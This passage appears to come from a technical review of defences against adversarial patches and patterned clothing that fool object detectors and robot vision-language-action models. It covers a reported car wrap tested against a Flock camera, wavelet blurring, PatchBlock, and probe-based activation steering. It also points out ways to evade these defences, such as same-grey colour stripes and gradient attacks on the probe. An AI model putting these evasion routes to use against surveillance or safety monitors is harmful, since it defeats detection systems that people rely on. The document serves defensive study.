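The pattern came from noRecognition, a project by the security researcher Bill Swearingen. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes how his program tests a pattern on detection software and adjusts it if the software still recognizes the object. Swearingen said he had run about 31 million tests and could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he had tried. He and Donut Media, which makes car videos, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in the pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose systems read number plates and identify vehicles. The test took place at Def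 Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas.

Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." The security company Bitdefender reported that the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing, although Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge. Carscoops cautioned in *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

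The video, which came out around the start of September, was less impressive. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the software was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera saves a photograph only when confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car after the team wrapped its bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. The pattern's designer took part in the test. Carscoops gives no count of successful and failed passes, so the video shows that the camera can miss a car covered this way, but not how often.

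A finder could be useful for a camera like this even if it cannot repair the picture. Liu and colleagues note that their mask can also serve as an alarm. If the camera saved every picture with a large suspicious area, it could catch the Yaris, and anyone looking at the photograph would see a car. But the finder would first have to detect the pattern, which is difficult with unfamiliar textures. It might also raise alarms for vans with colourful advertising.

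### Blurring patterned clothing

Adversarial Spectrum Defense, the wavelet method by Zhang and colleagues, blurs suspicious areas instead of blacking them out. A blurred shirt keeps its general colour and outline, which can help a detector recognize the person wearing it.

The defence first converts the image to grey and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. For a block with values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it computes three differences:

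h = (b + d − a − c) / 2

v = (c + d − a − b) / 2

g = (a + d − b − c) / 2

The strength of the detail is √(h² + v² + g²). The defence averages this strength over neighbouring blocks and marks areas where the average exceeds 0.17. It then replaces each block with a single value, (a + b + c + d) / 2, and repeats the procedure on the smaller image. This replacement doubles the brightness of a uniform area, so the threshold doubles too.

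Vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 have a strength of 0.2 at the first scale, so the defence marks them. If the stripes are two pixels wide and line up with the blocks, every block is uniform and the first scale misses them. At the second scale their strength is 0.4, which exceeds the new threshold of 0.34. Zhang and colleagues use three scales and combine the masks.

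Coarser scales find broader patterns but may also mark the outline of a small person. The defence therefore runs the detector four times, on the untouched image and on versions blurred using one, two and three scales, and then merges the boxes, so a hidden person needs to be found in only one version. Merging seems to make the defence weaker against patches that create false objects, because a false box from the untouched image would enter the merged result.

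Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of clothing, one with a repeating pattern and one with four-colour camouflage. For the filmed tests, they made real clothes designed to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN and took 192 frames for each kind from videos of people wearing them. For the adaptive tests, they used computer-generated people and optimized the patterns against each defence. The table gives average precision (AP) for detecting people.

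| Defence | Filmed, repeating pattern | Filmed, camouflage | Adaptive, repeating pattern | Adaptive, camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Segment and Complete | 60.8 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Jedi | 80.4 | 92.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 0.4 | 98.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Adversarial Spectrum Defense | 85.9 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Adversarially trained detector | 99.0 | 100.0 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
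| The same, with Adversarial Spectrum Defense | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

A defence that fills the masked area with black can sometimes help even when the pattern covers the clothing, as Segment and Complete did when it scored 60.8. This may be because the head and legs stay visible or because the mask covers only part of the pattern. Segment and Complete did not help against the filmed camouflage. With an ordinary detector, none of the defences gave much protection against adaptive patterns.

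The adversarially trained detector alone handled the filmed clothes almost perfectly, so those tests cannot show whether adding blurring helps. In the adaptive tests, adding blurring to this detector gained 41 points on the repeating pattern and 15 on the camouflage. The gain on camouflage was probably smaller because its colours limit the contrast that the defence detects.

The gain also depends on the detector. With an adversarially trained YOLOv8, the combination averaged 57.8 over two patch attacks and the two clothing attacks, only 4.7 points above Local Gradients Smoothing with the same detector. It scored about 10 points above the adversarially trained detector alone, which the paper claims as its lead over previous defences.

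Zhang and colleagues argue that the two parts complement each other because a pattern weak enough to escape the wavelet measurement can change the pixels only slightly, and adversarial training handles slight changes. But their proof shows only the converse, that slight pixel changes produce weak wavelet signals. Large changes can produce weak signals too. A uniform area has a strength of zero whatever its colour, and so do red and green stripes that the defence converts to the same grey.

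Their low-contrast attack excludes strong colour contrasts of this kind, but another attack, which penalized the wavelet strengths directly, could in principle have found them. That attack was the most successful of the three against the combined defence, although AP against ordinary patches stayed at 88.0. An attack restricted to colours with the same grey value would test the argument more directly.

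### The cost on small devices

Adversarial Spectrum Defense runs the detector on four versions of every image, which increased the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. With a single blurred version it took 23.3 milliseconds, but AP against ordinary patches fell from 88.0 to 78.9. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video.

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) is a defence designed for the small computers in vehicles, robots and cameras. It runs on the main processor, leaving the graphics processor free for the protected model. It slides a 50-by-50-pixel window over the image and, like PAD, computes the mutual information between each window and its neighbours. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found abnormally high values in patches, which is consistent with PAD's formulas.

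An isolation forest then looks for unusual windows. It repeatedly splits the windows by their values, and a window that ends up alone after only a few splits is probably an outlier. Chattopadhyay and colleagues speed this up by choosing informative splits instead of random ones. PatchBlock treats the most unusual 1% of windows as suspicious and simplifies them with singular value decomposition. This writes each window as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. PatchBlock keeps only enough of the strongest patterns to account for 85% to 90% of the variation. Plain stripes consist of a single such pattern, so a striped patch might pass through almost unchanged.

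In tests on a laptop, Brown and colleagues' patch reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 79.5% to 3.0%, and PatchBlock restored it to 68.7%. For a vision transformer, PatchBlock raised accuracy from 0% to 77.9%, compared with 83.9% on clean images.

The detection results look even better but probably come from few photographs. A printable patch aimed at YOLO detectors reduced detection of people in INRIA photographs from 100% to 14.28%, and PatchBlock restored average precision to 92.86%. The last two percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test set may have been tiny.

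On the smallest device, a Jetson Orin Nano, PatchBlock took 0.32 seconds for a 224-by-224 image, whereas ResNet-50 took 0.07. For person detection at 416 by 416 pixels, PatchBlock took 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 19 metres. Processing several images at once increases the number of images per second, but each image still has to wait for the defence to finish. In the PatchBlock paper's comparison with Jedi, PatchBlock was faster, at 0.32 seconds per image compared with 1.13, and used about a third of the energy, at 15.8 joules per batch compared with 48.9.

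Chattopadhyay and colleagues say they assume an attacker who knows the defence, PatchBlock. But they tested it against standard attacks on classifiers and detectors, and report no attack optimized against it.

### Detecting a patch inside a robot's control model

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) defend such models by looking for signs of the patch in the internal activations and changing those activations instead of masking the image.

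They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the activations as a combination of a few learned features. They then switch a patch on and off in simulated trials and choose the feature whose activity follows the patch most consistently. A separate linear probe learns to detect the patch from the activations. It computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability. When this probability exceeds a threshold, the defence changes the activations h to

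h − λzd

where z is the strength of the chosen feature, d its direction and λ the amount to remove. In the main attack tests, λ was between 0.2 and 0.3, so the defence removed only 20% to 30% of the feature's contribution.

Horiba and colleagues tested two models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, on ten simulated tasks. The patch appeared for three or ten intervals of ten frames each, or stayed visible throughout. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot completed its task.

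| When the patch was visible | π0.5, no defence | π0.5, defended | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.4 | 54.6 | 41.4 | 36.6 |
| Three intervals | 46.8 | 49.2 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Ten intervals | 26.0 | 32.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Throughout | 12.4 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The largest gain, from 26.0% to 32.4%, is 32 more successes in 500 trials. The other three gains are 5 to 12 successes and could easily be due to chance. When Horiba and colleagues replaced the probe with perfect knowledge of when the patch was visible, success in the ten-interval test was 29.2%, lower than with the probe. Perfect knowledge should not make the defence worse, so differences of a few points probably mean little. The defence did not help when the patch stayed in view, as a sticker in the robot's workspace probably would.

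The defence produced much larger gains against an ordinary picture of a robot gripper. Ten appearances of this picture reduced π0.5's success rate to 4.4%, and the defence raised it to 33.6%. The picture did more harm than the optimized patch, although it was not optimized against the model, so the main attack was far from the worst case.

The probe was also trained on the same patches it was later tested on. The version trained on the optimized patch flagged every frame with a random-noise patch, but only 6% of frames with a white patch and 2% with a black one. It may therefore miss patches that look different from its training patches, as a segmenter trained on noisy squares may.

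Horiba and colleagues worked only in simulation and report no attack designed to evade the probe. Such an attack would be easy to set up because the probe's weighted sum has an exact gradient. An attacker with the weights could use it to lower the sum while still pushing the robot's movements off course, without the approximations that complicate attacks on a mask.
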